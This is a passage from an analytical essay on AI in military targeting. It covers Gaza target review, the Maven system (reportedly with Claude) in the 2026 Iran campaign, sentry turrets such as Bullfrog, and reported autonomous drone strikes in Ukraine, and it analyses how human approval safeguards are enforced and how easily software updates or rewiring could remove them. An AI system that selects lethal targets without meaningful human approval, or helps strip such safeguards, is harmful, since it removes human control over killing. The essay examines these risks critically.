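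Suppose the air force bombs 100 houses, each containing one target and ten civilians, and ten of the targets are civilians wrongly marked as militants. The strikes kill 1,010 civilians, including those ten. A perfect reviewer would cancel the ten mistaken strikes and save 110 people. The other 900 civilians would still die in permitted strikes on correctly identified militants.

Software still mattered because it made such rules usable on a huge scale. In previous wars an officer had to build a case against each person by hand, which was possible for a few dozen senior commanders but not for tens of thousands of junior members. Yossi Sariel, who led Unit 8200, had written before the war that people were a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets.

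Software also helped estimate how many civilians a strike would kill. A soldier told the Post that his unit assessed about 50 buildings in northern Gaza by counting the phones that connected to a nearby tower and dividing by the district's estimated population. If the result for a building was 25% or less, the system showed a green light and a commander could consider bombing it. The method missed young children and anyone whose phone had run out of power, so even a commander who read every result carefully would have relied on incomplete counts.

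Approvals also went out of date. Eight officers told the Times that hours often passed between the assessment of civilian risk and the strike. In November 2023 the air force tried to kill a money changer linked to Islamic Jihad seven hours after anyone had last checked where he was. He had left, and the bomb killed two women.

### What 1,000 targets in a day shows about review in Iran

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026), though other accounts give a slightly higher number. Much of the attention went to the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that combines the Pentagon's image recognition with many other data sources. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published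 by the Washington think tank CSIS, a user can select an object that the AI has detected, compare the weapons available to attack it, and order the strike, all on the same screen. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before the system existed.

Fifty people each working a 12-hour shift could review a thousand targets in a day and spend 36 minutes on each one, so the average rate of one target every 86 seconds does not show how long each review took. Planners also prepare many targets before a war. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes a process in which intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets and a separate list of places not to strike, specialists choose the weapons, and a lawyer advises the commander. Most of the first day's targets could have been ones that people had examined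 months earlier.

Later weeks might reveal more, because prepared targets run out. The Israeli air force used up much of its vetted list within days and then relied on automated systems to find more. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets, or about 340 a day, in the first 38 days of the Iran campaign, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Nobody has said publicly how many of them were new or how many people reviewed them.

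The best public figure for how quickly one person can approve targets is from 2024. The Conversation's *Gaza war* cites a Bloomberg report that a Maven operator could sign off on 80 targets an hour (one every 45 seconds), compared with 30 (one every two minutes) without the software. The figure describes what an operator could do at one step, not what happened in Iran, and other people may check the target before or afterwards.

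Software that takes over data collection can speed up targeting without reducing the time people spend analysing each target. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said that people used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If software did all the collecting, the same staff could handle about 33 times as many targets and analyse each one for as long as before. CSIS also says that the system speeds up decisions without loss of rigour, but gives no figures for how often users reject bad targets. It cites exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. Cukor's estimate can explain about a 33-fold cut in staff, but this was a hundredfold cut. Many of the 2,000 may have had other duties. If they didn't, the software must have taken over some of the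 analysis, or people did less of it.

### Maven's role and the school in Minab

The evidence that AI helped to choose targets in Iran is fairly strong. Admiral Cooper, who commanded the campaign, confirmed that his forces used a variety of AI tools to sift data but did not name them, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. The Arms Control Association reports that senior US officials said Maven had identified top-priority targets and helped to select the weapons.

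The role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, which Maven's users could consult, is less clear. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* quotes a Washington Post report, based on unnamed sources, that Maven "powered by Claude" suggested and ranked hundreds of targets and supplied their coordinates. Defense One says Claude does not recommend targets directly but helps the other parts of Maven work together. Both accounts could be true if the Post's sources were describing the combined system.

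The claim that human review in Iran became a rubber stamp has much weaker support. Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* attributes it to experts, and no officer appears to have described approving Iranian targets the way B. described approving names in Gaza. Cooper's assurance that humans always make the final decision doesn't refute the claim, since B. also made a final decision about every name. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to discuss Maven's performance, according to Al-Monitor's *AI war* (2026).

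On the first day of the campaign, a Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them pupils. Defense One summarises the Pentagon's preliminary findings, which the New York Times reported. The building had once been part of the military base next door, but was fenced off from it some time between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change, and the school became a target.

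The preliminary findings do not establish Defense One's conclusion that the software let planners select targets faster than people could verify them, though it may be right. The information was about a decade out of date, and a slow, entirely manual process using the same database could have led to the same strike. Maven draws on the agency's databases, so it may have passed the error along, but no public evidence shows that it proposed the school. A reviewer might have noticed the fence in a recent satellite image, but checking the target against the agency's records would not have revealed the error.

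## How far turrets and drones in service are from full autonomy

In Gaza and Iran, software proposed targets and people sent separate weapons to strike them. In an automated turret or an attack drone, the recognition software is in the same machine as the gun or warhead, so an army might have to change very little to remove the person from the decision. Russell predicted in 2019 that it would be a short step from group approval to fully autonomous tanks and aircraft.

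How far a weapon is from full autonomy depends partly on what stops it from firing without a person. ATLAS had no physical link between its software and the trigger, so somebody would have to alter every turret by hand to let it fire by itself. If the safeguard is a software setting, one update can remove it from every weapon at once. If it is only an order, the weapon can already fire by itself and the army only has to allow it.

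The table compares six guns. Most entries are based on claims by manufacturers or armies, and no outsider appears to have published a test of the safeguards.

| Weapon | What the software does | What the person does | What enforces the person's step | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGR-A1 (South Korea) | Detects and tracks people | Decides whether to fire | Unclear, because accounts of an automatic mode conflict | The maker |
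| Super aEgis II (South Korea) | Detects, tracks and aims | Unlocks the gun with a password, then permits fire | Software | The maker's engineers |
| Sentry Tech (Israel) | Sensors report movement and direct the gun to it | Identifies the target and fires by remote control | The remote controls, and orders | The Israeli military, through the press |
| Bullfrog (United States) | Detects, identifies, tracks and aims | Approves fire | Software | The maker |
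| Sky Sentinel (Ukraine) | Detects, tracks, aims and apparently fires | Sets up and supervises | Apparently nothing for each shot | A government fundraising platform |
| Turret used by more than ten Ukrainian units | Detects, tracks and computes the aim | Unclear | Perhaps an order | Ukraine's defence ministry |

### Sentry guns in South Korea and Israel

Samsung Techwin presented the SGR-A1 in 2006 as a guard for South Korea's border with the North. It is a machine gun with day and night cameras, and it can demand a password from anyone who approaches. A Samsung engineer told the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in 2007 that a human should make the ultimate decision to shoot, but the same article mentioned an automatic mode in which the robot could fire without a human decision. In 2010 a company spokesman told the newspaper *Stars and Stripes* that the guns could not fire automatically at what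 they detected. Both accounts could be right if the army received guns without the automatic mode, or with the mode switched off. Switching it off would be a much weaker safeguard than leaving it out, because somebody could switch it back on.

The SGR-A1's software also has a simpler task than that of ATLAS. Almost nobody is supposed to walk through the demilitarised zone, so the gun can treat any person there as a possible intruder without having to tell a soldier from a farmer. A North Korean soldier crossing the zone to defect would also be treated as a possible intruder, so he still depends on someone noticing that he is defecting.

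The Super aEgis II, a heavier gun from the South Korean company DoDAAM, developed in the opposite direction from the one Russell predicted. Its engineers told the BBC in 2015 that the original version could fire by itself, but that all their customers asked for safeguards because they were afraid it might make a mistake. An operator now has to enter a password to unlock the gun and then give permission to shoot. The gun still supports Russell on the engineering, since the company could presumably restore the original version.

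Israel installed Sentry Tech, made by state-owned Rafael, along the fence around Gaza. Soldiers in a control room watch the video, ask a commander for permission and fire with a joystick. *Defense News* reported in 2007 that the Israeli military hoped to eventually let the system work without human intervention, but that commanders meant to keep a person in the loop at least at first. The military does not appear to have announced that change in the nearly two decades since, which suggests that even if a system is close to full autonomy, an army can wait a long time before taking the remaining steps.

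### The Bullfrog and targets on the ground

In July 2026 the US Marine Corps chose the Bullfrog, a robotic gun mount from a company in Austin, Texas, for its Light Marine Air Defense Integrated System, a counter-drone system carried on two all-terrain vehicles. TechSpot values the prototype contract at $6.2 million, but *US Marine Corps awards contract for L-MADIS autonomous weapon* describes the amount as undisclosed. The mount weighs about 300 pounds and carries a 7.62mm machine gun with an effective range of 800 metres. The software finds and aims at a target, and an operator approves the shot. The company claims that a kill can cost as little as $10, while the missiles that armies now fire at cheap drones can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars each.

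The company sells Bullfrog as a defence against drones, but its promotional footage shows the gun switching from objects in the air to targets on the ground. The company then told The Register, a technology news site, that Bullfrog can identify and target people but cannot engage them without human oversight, according to TechSpot. A representative said that "robust software protections" prevent the gun from attacking anyone or anything entirely by itself.

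The company agrees in its reply that the gun can aim at people, but the reply is less reassuring about whether a person must approve each shot. The protections are in software, and the company does not say who can change them. "Human oversight" is also looser than approval of each shot, since it could describe a person who only watches the gun.

TechSpot concludes that the final button press means little when the software selects, tracks and recommends the target. That is possible, but nobody has published figures on how often Bullfrog's operators reject a bad proposal. The rate may differ between drones and people, because a small drone flying straight at a vehicle is usually easier to judge than a man standing 600 metres away with something in his hands.

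The Pentagon exempts the supervised defence of crewed vehicles from senior review, for attacks on objects but not people. The Marines might therefore be able to let Bullfrog fire at incoming drones by itself without that review, and there would be a good case for doing so. But Bullfrog would use the same gun, camera and motors against a person, so only software and orders would then stop it from firing by itself at somebody on the ground.

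The word "autonomous" is a poor guide to what a weapon does. Bullfrog's maker, Allen Control Systems, calls it an "autonomous weapon system" in a press release about the Marine contract, which by the Pentagon's definition would mean that it needs no approval to fire. Russell gave the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee a similar example from Turkey. The maker of the Kargu, a small Turkish attack drone, had advertised it as capable of autonomous hits on human targets. At the UN talks in May 2023, the Turkish ambassador denied that the Kargu had ever been autonomous or that anyone had claimed it was, but Russell had kept archived copies of the advertisements. Neither the maker's statement nor the government's is strong evidence by itself, because makers have reasons to promise autonomy to buyers and governments have reasons to deny it in diplomatic talks.

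### Ukraine's turrets

Ukraine uses automated turrets mainly against drones. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* counts such guns among the technologies that are becoming increasingly viable, and pictures one, Sky Sentinel. United24, the Ukrainian government's fundraising platform, presented Sky Sentinel in 2025 as a turret that finds, tracks and shoots at aircraft with very little human involvement. If that is accurate, Sky Sentinel is already at or near the end of Russell's journey, though its targets are mostly Shaheds, the uncrewed long-range attack drones that Russia sends at Ukrainian cities. A mistake could still hit a friendly aircraft, as happened with Patriot, and bullets that miss could hurt people on the ground.

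More than ten Ukrainian units are deploying another turret, according to Army Technology. It is meant to protect soldiers from drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. Jamming can't stop these drones because they do not use radio. The turret detects and tracks the drone and works out its path faster than a human operator could. Ukraine's government-backed technology cluster, Brave1, developed it with the military, apparently by adding an AI module to the Khyzhak, a remotely operated gun that the defence ministry authorised in July 2025.

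Within about a year, the Khyzhak turret seems to have gone from being aimed by a soldier using remote control to being aimed by software. Army Technology describes this as part of a transition to full autonomy, but its account of the turret covers detection, tracking and aiming, and leaves out who decides to fire. Automating the aim does not require automating the approval, but it leaves less to build for anyone who wants to do so.

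### The ten-drone test near Chasiv Yar

Most attack drones with machine vision still leave the choice of target to a person. Digi24's *„Viespile” și „Bondarii” ucigași care au speriat Kremlinul*, a Romanian account of New York Times reporting, describes how a Ukrainian pilot called Lipa attacked a Russian drone team in abandoned warehouses near the border. After jamming stopped two ordinary drones, Lipa flew a Bumblebee, made by a company run by former Google chief Eric Schmidt. He selected the target and pressed a button, and the software took over. He lost contact on the approach, but the drone kept correcting its course and struck the building. The manufacturer says Bumblebees have flown more than 1,000 combat missions.

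The operator approves a single target, but there is a delay between approval and attack. The main risk is that the target changes or the software drifts to another object after the link fails.

In one test, ten Ukrainian quadcopters reportedly operated without a person choosing their targets. Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, who now runs the drone company Aero Center, described the test to New Scientist in June 2026. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Украинские дроны получили режим "Терминатор"*, it took place about two years earlier, during a counter-attack near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. The drones flew three to five kilometres to the front in about ten minutes, then switched to what the developers called "Terminator" mode, in which they searched a set area and attacked any enemy target they found. They kept radio silence and sent back no video. Pilots later flew ordinary drones over the area and saw a wrecked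 truck and dead Russian soldiers.

This would be the clearest case of approval by description, since a person chose an area and the software chose every target in it. The evidence that it happened is weak. It comes from one person, Kokhanovskyy, who works in the drone business, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it and probably won't. Official policy forbids what he described, so it would be an odd thing to invent, but a drone developer may gain from a reputation for being first.

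The evidence that the drones killed anyone is weaker still. Nobody saw the attacks, and artillery and piloted drones were destroying trucks and killing soldiers on that part of the front every day. RBC-Ukraine nevertheless calls the conclusion unambiguous. Reports differ on how many bodies the pilots saw. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) gives the number as "a couple" and adds that the drones' effectiveness compared with human pilots is unknown. Even if the drones caused all the damage, several of the ten may have hit nothing, or something else.

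Small Wars Journal suggests that this, if confirmed, would be the first publicly reported use of fully autonomous weapons against people in combat. But a UN panel made a similar report in 2021, saying that forces in Libya had programmed Kargu drones to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that those drones had killed anyone either.

RBC-Ukraine and Small Wars Journal both report that Ukraine's policy prohibits the use of AI in the final stage of an interception. Taken literally, this would rule out the Bumblebee, whose software operates in that stage. The rule presumably covers the decision to attack and not the steering. Even then, it is hard to reconcile with tests that Ukraine is conducting in Russian-occupied Crimea of systems that select targets independently. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, described these tests in July 2026. Meduza's *NYT*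 (2026) reports no known deaths from those attacks. The government may have made an unpublished exception for tests, or for targets such as fuel depots, in which case the policy doesn't reliably show how the drones are used.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone dived toward a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front. It hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Ukrainian officials and drone experts concluded that no pilot was steering it. The New York Times published their findings in August, and the other reports of the case all rely on that investigation. For example, Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, writes that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop, but adds no independent confirmation.

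Meduza reports that the drone was a Molniya, a cheap model that looks like a miniature aeroplane, and that it was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. The Molniyas that investigators examined had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. They carried Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars. Officials said that the computer's memory was not encrypted, so experts could view the terrain pictures the drone used to navigate and read code that showed which kinds of object the drone had been trained to attack.

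The missing antennas are the weakest evidence of autonomy because, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* explains, a drone without one could be following a programmed route to fixed coordinates. The code is much stronger evidence, because a drone that only flies to coordinates doesn't need to recognise propane tanks. But the public has only the Ukrainian experts' account of what the code contains, and Ukraine has an obvious interest in the story.

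Journalists saw two drones that had failed to explode and photographed the computer in each. Nvidia confirmed that the device in the photograph was its product, as The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) also reports. The wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the New York Times article. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, called the Nvidia module the best evidence that Russia is experimenting with autonomous AI, but said the deaths would be a first documented case only if the findings hold up.

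The evidence therefore confirms fairly well that Russia has sent drones with onboard recognition computers against Zaporizhzhia. The fatal drone was quite likely one of them, though this is less certain. The evidence for both claims is much stronger than the evidence for the Ukrainian test.

But the software probably decided less in Zaporizhzhia. According to the investigators, Russian operators had programmed the drone to fly to that particular petrol station, and the software only chose what to hit there, probably the propane tanks. A person had already decided to attack a petrol station in a city, which is normally a civilian object. The drone was arguably even semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definitions, because an operator had selected the site and the seeker only had to find the right part of it.

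The deaths are also weak evidence about recognition errors, because the drone may have recognised the tanks and flown into a wall on the way. A pilot might have avoided the wall, but a drone flying to fixed coordinates might have hit it too. Digi24's *„În câțiva ani, vom trăi ca în filmul Terminatorul”*, another summary of the New York Times investigation, notes that drones of this kind can be more precise than ones programmed with coordinates. Greater precision would not have protected people at the petrol station if the aim was to blow up its propane tanks.

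Small Wars Journal warns that autonomous weapons will make violations harder to investigate, because they may leave no operator logs or video. The Zaporizhzhia case partly contradicts this, because a drone that chooses its own target has to carry a description of that target, and investigators who recover the drone intact may be able to read the description. Russia could make this much harder by encrypting the memory in future drones.

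### Jamming, speed and staff shortages

The Harpy has been finding and attacking radars by itself for decades. When more than a dozen developers, drone makers and analysts told Euromaidan Press that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, they were mostly talking about drones that search for vehicles and soldiers with a camera. They disagreed about how much remained to be done. A drone developer in Ukraine's National Guard who goes by "Walrus" said that both sides already have the capability but don't use it widely, and expected that to change within 18 months. Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, said the automatic decision-making component was still missing.

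Jamming is the reason most people give for removing the human operator. A piloted drone is useless once its radio link fails, while a drone that can find its own target carries on. But Lipa's attack shows that a person can still choose the target while the link works and let the software finish the attack. The software has to choose only when the drone must pass through heavy jamming before anyone can see what is on the other side. Fibre-optic cable also gets around jamming, because it keeps the pilot connected all the way to the target. According to the Institute for the Study of War (2025), both armies had trouble getting machine-learning drones to work at the front in 2024 and early 2025 and turned to producing more fibre-optic drones.

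Drones controlled by cable have increased the need for turrets, because soldiers cannot jam them and have to shoot them down. If six drones approach a gun with Bullfrog's range of 800 metres at 100 km/h, they cover that distance in about 29 seconds. An operator who takes three seconds to approve each one uses 18 of those seconds, which leaves 11 for aiming and shooting. Approving the six as a group would save 15 seconds. For turrets, the need for speed is therefore a stronger argument for autonomy than the risk of jamming, since the operator is often nearby or connected by cable.

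A shortage of soldiers also adds to the pressure for autonomy. Walrus said that autonomy would let one operator control strikes on several targets at once. It would also let crews launch from farther away, which matters because Russia has made a priority of hunting drone pilots. Kokhanovskyy's company is now building ALITA, an air defence battery with 64 interceptor drones. RBC-Ukraine reports that it will need two people and cut staffing by 70 to 80%, which implies that the same battery would otherwise need seven to ten. An operator is supposed to give the final command for each interception. If 64 targets arrived together and each approval took five seconds, the two operators would need 160 seconds to approve them all, and a Shahed flying at 180 km/h would travel eight kilometres in that time. The operators would therefore be under considerable pressure to approve targets in groups.

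These pressures suggest a somewhat different route to full autonomy from the one Russell described in 2019. He expected group approval to lead there, and a battery like ALITA could well go that way. But the Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia seem to have developed from drones for which a pilot chose a single target. Engineers first had the software steer the last few hundred metres to that target and then let it do some of the choosing, and a rule against group approval would not have stopped this.

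Some officials want to go further on principle. Fedorov, then defence minister, compared autonomous weapons to nuclear weapons and argued that countries that have them will be protected, according to Dnes.bg's *Настъпват роботите-убийци*. Russell makes a similar comparison but draws the opposite conclusion, because he thinks small autonomous weapons could kill as many people as a nuclear bomb but would be cheap enough to spread the way rifles do. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will end human targeting altogether.

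### Reliability, law and reluctant commanders

The main obstacle is that the software still misses many targets. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that AI-assisted drones regularly failed to detect targets that good human pilots could see, including tanks in open fields. He thought it was only a matter of time before the software overcame this. The founder of Lancelot Systems, a German company that works with Ukraine, says its model identifies Russian targets with over 80% certainty. In his demonstration, that was a percentage displayed above each vehicle, so it seems to be the program's confidence score. The Air Force's experience shows that such a score can be very different from the program's accuracy.

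Drones also have trouble steering to a target after locking on. Russia's Lancet-3 attack drones had glitches in their automatic lock-on mode in late 2023 and early 2024, and the Institute for the Study of War cites footage of one that locked on to an armoured vehicle and turned away at the last moment. Better cameras and processors help, but single-use drones have to be cheap, and the extra weight leaves less room for explosives. Opponents also adapt by disguising targets. After Ukraine attacked Russian air bases in Operation Spiderweb in 2025, Russian crews put paint and tyres on their aircraft, apparently to confuse image recognition.

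Commanders worry about false alarms as well as missed targets, because a false alarm can lead a drone to attack friendly troops or civilians. Russia and Ukraine both use Soviet-designed tanks, so a program that correctly recognises the model may still be unable to distinguish a Russian tank from a Ukrainian one. InternetUA cites the risk of friendly fire, the risk to civilians and the careful planning required as reasons why the "Terminator" test remained a one-off. An army can reduce the risk of friendly fire by sending drones only to areas where none of its own soldiers could be, but it may not know which areas those are when the front is moving.

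Russell told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that a commander who mistakenly approves a strike on a wedding is in a different legal position from one who launches a weapon known to be incapable of telling a wedding from a military target, because the second has deliberately used an indiscriminate weapon. He thought that American policymakers took this seriously, and that this was one reason autonomous weapons had arrived so slowly. Another was that many of the best AI researchers refused to work on them.

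Four years earlier, he had predicted that the journey to full autonomy would be short. He still did not think the engineering was hard. He told the committee that a self-driving car has to be far more reliable than a weapon, and that the Manhattan Project took about two years, starting from much less certain science. He was surprised that armies had not moved faster. His 2019 forecast therefore seems more accurate about what engineers could build than about what armies would do with it. No army appears to have put a fully autonomous tank into service by late 2026, whereas ground-attack drones have at least come close.

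Buyers' and commanders' preferences have also slowed the move to full autonomy. Customers for the Super aEgis II asked for safeguards that no treaty required. In Ukraine, some commanders resisted Fedorov's plans because they thought a quick switch to uncrewed fighting was unrealistic in muddy trenches, Dnes.bg reports. This resistance may fade as the software improves, since much of it is a judgement that the weapons don't work well enough. Small Wars Journal predicts that commanders under pressure may come to see removing the person as a practical necessity and not wait for formal approval from their superiors. Where the safeguard is a software setting, they might not need new equipment to remove the person.

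### Russell's proposals for weapon design

Russell's answer to this problem is to make the setting impossible to change in software alone. He told the committee in 2023 that a treaty banning autonomous weapons should also restrict the physical design of weapons with human pilots. Otherwise inspectors could find only piloted drones at a factory, and the army could reprogram them all at the press of a button after the inspectors left.

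He suggested two rules. The first would require an "air gap", a physical separation between any onboard computer and the circuits that fire the weapon or release its bomb. The computer could fly the drone or aim the gun, but firing would require a signal from a person. The second would require a reasonable match between the number of piloted weapons and the number of stations for piloting them. A country with 100,000 drones and 200 stations would have to explain how people could pilot them all.

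Russell's proposed ban would apply to making the weapons in large numbers, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors watch for industrial chemicals being diverted into weapons. The ban would not restrict the software, which he thinks will spread whatever governments do, since much of it is already public.

An air gap suits a turret fairly well because a mechanic has to work on each gun to bridge it, and an inspector can open one up to check. Russell himself thought ATLAS's separate trigger easy to get around, and any mechanic who can install a gap can also bridge it, but converting many guns would take time. If each alteration took two hours, ten mechanics working eight-hour days would need 25 days to convert 1,000 turrets, while a software update might take an afternoon. That delay might give other governments time to notice. The gap would also make Jette's approval by list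 harder to build, because the software could not release the second shot by itself.

Requiring a gunner to pull a real trigger would not make the approval better informed. A gunner who pulls it whenever a box appears on the screen satisfies the rule. A trigger pull also doesn't show how many decisions the gunner has made. If the gunner holds the trigger down while the software swings the gun from one target to the next, one human action covers all of them.

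The rule works much less well for drones that explode on impact. Such a drone attacks by flying into something, so the software that steers it also, in effect, aims and fires it. Suppose the treaty required a person to arm the warhead by radio. If the signal had to come at the last moment, jamming would defeat the drone, and armies would be reluctant to accept the requirement. If the person could arm it earlier, as soon as the target was in view, the software could still steer the armed drone somewhere else. A remotely operated weapon also needs a receiver for the person's signal, and inspectors would have to verify that this receiver did not accept commands from the computer next to it.

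The Zaporizhzhia case shows that Russia did not need a special factory for autonomous weapons. The Molniya is an existing military drone, and its computer is a civilian product that Nvidia doesn't sell in Russia but that buyers can get through resellers. A treaty therefore could not rely on finding suspicious factories. In one way this strengthens the case for restricting piloted drones as well, since Russell wanted the air gap to prevent this kind of conversion. He told the committee that a group such as Islamic State could convert civilian drones into weapons only in small numbers, and that human pilots would be more effective than autonomy at that scale. The Molniya, however, is already mass-produced, and heavy jamming may have taken away much of the human pilot's advantage.

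Counting piloting stations does not reliably show whether people fly an army's drones, because a station can be reused and an attack drone flies only once. A pilot who launches ten drones a day uses 900 in three months, so an army with a sensible reserve would hold hundreds of drones for every station even if a person flew each one. Stations are also cheap, and may consist of little more than a screen and a hand controller, so a government could buy thousands and leave them in a warehouse.

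The ratio would mean more for reusable weapons such as turrets, but software is changing how many weapons one person can reasonably supervise. ALITA would have 32 interceptors for each operator. A rule strict enough to expose a hidden autonomous force might therefore also forbid an anti-Shahed battery in which a person approves every interception.
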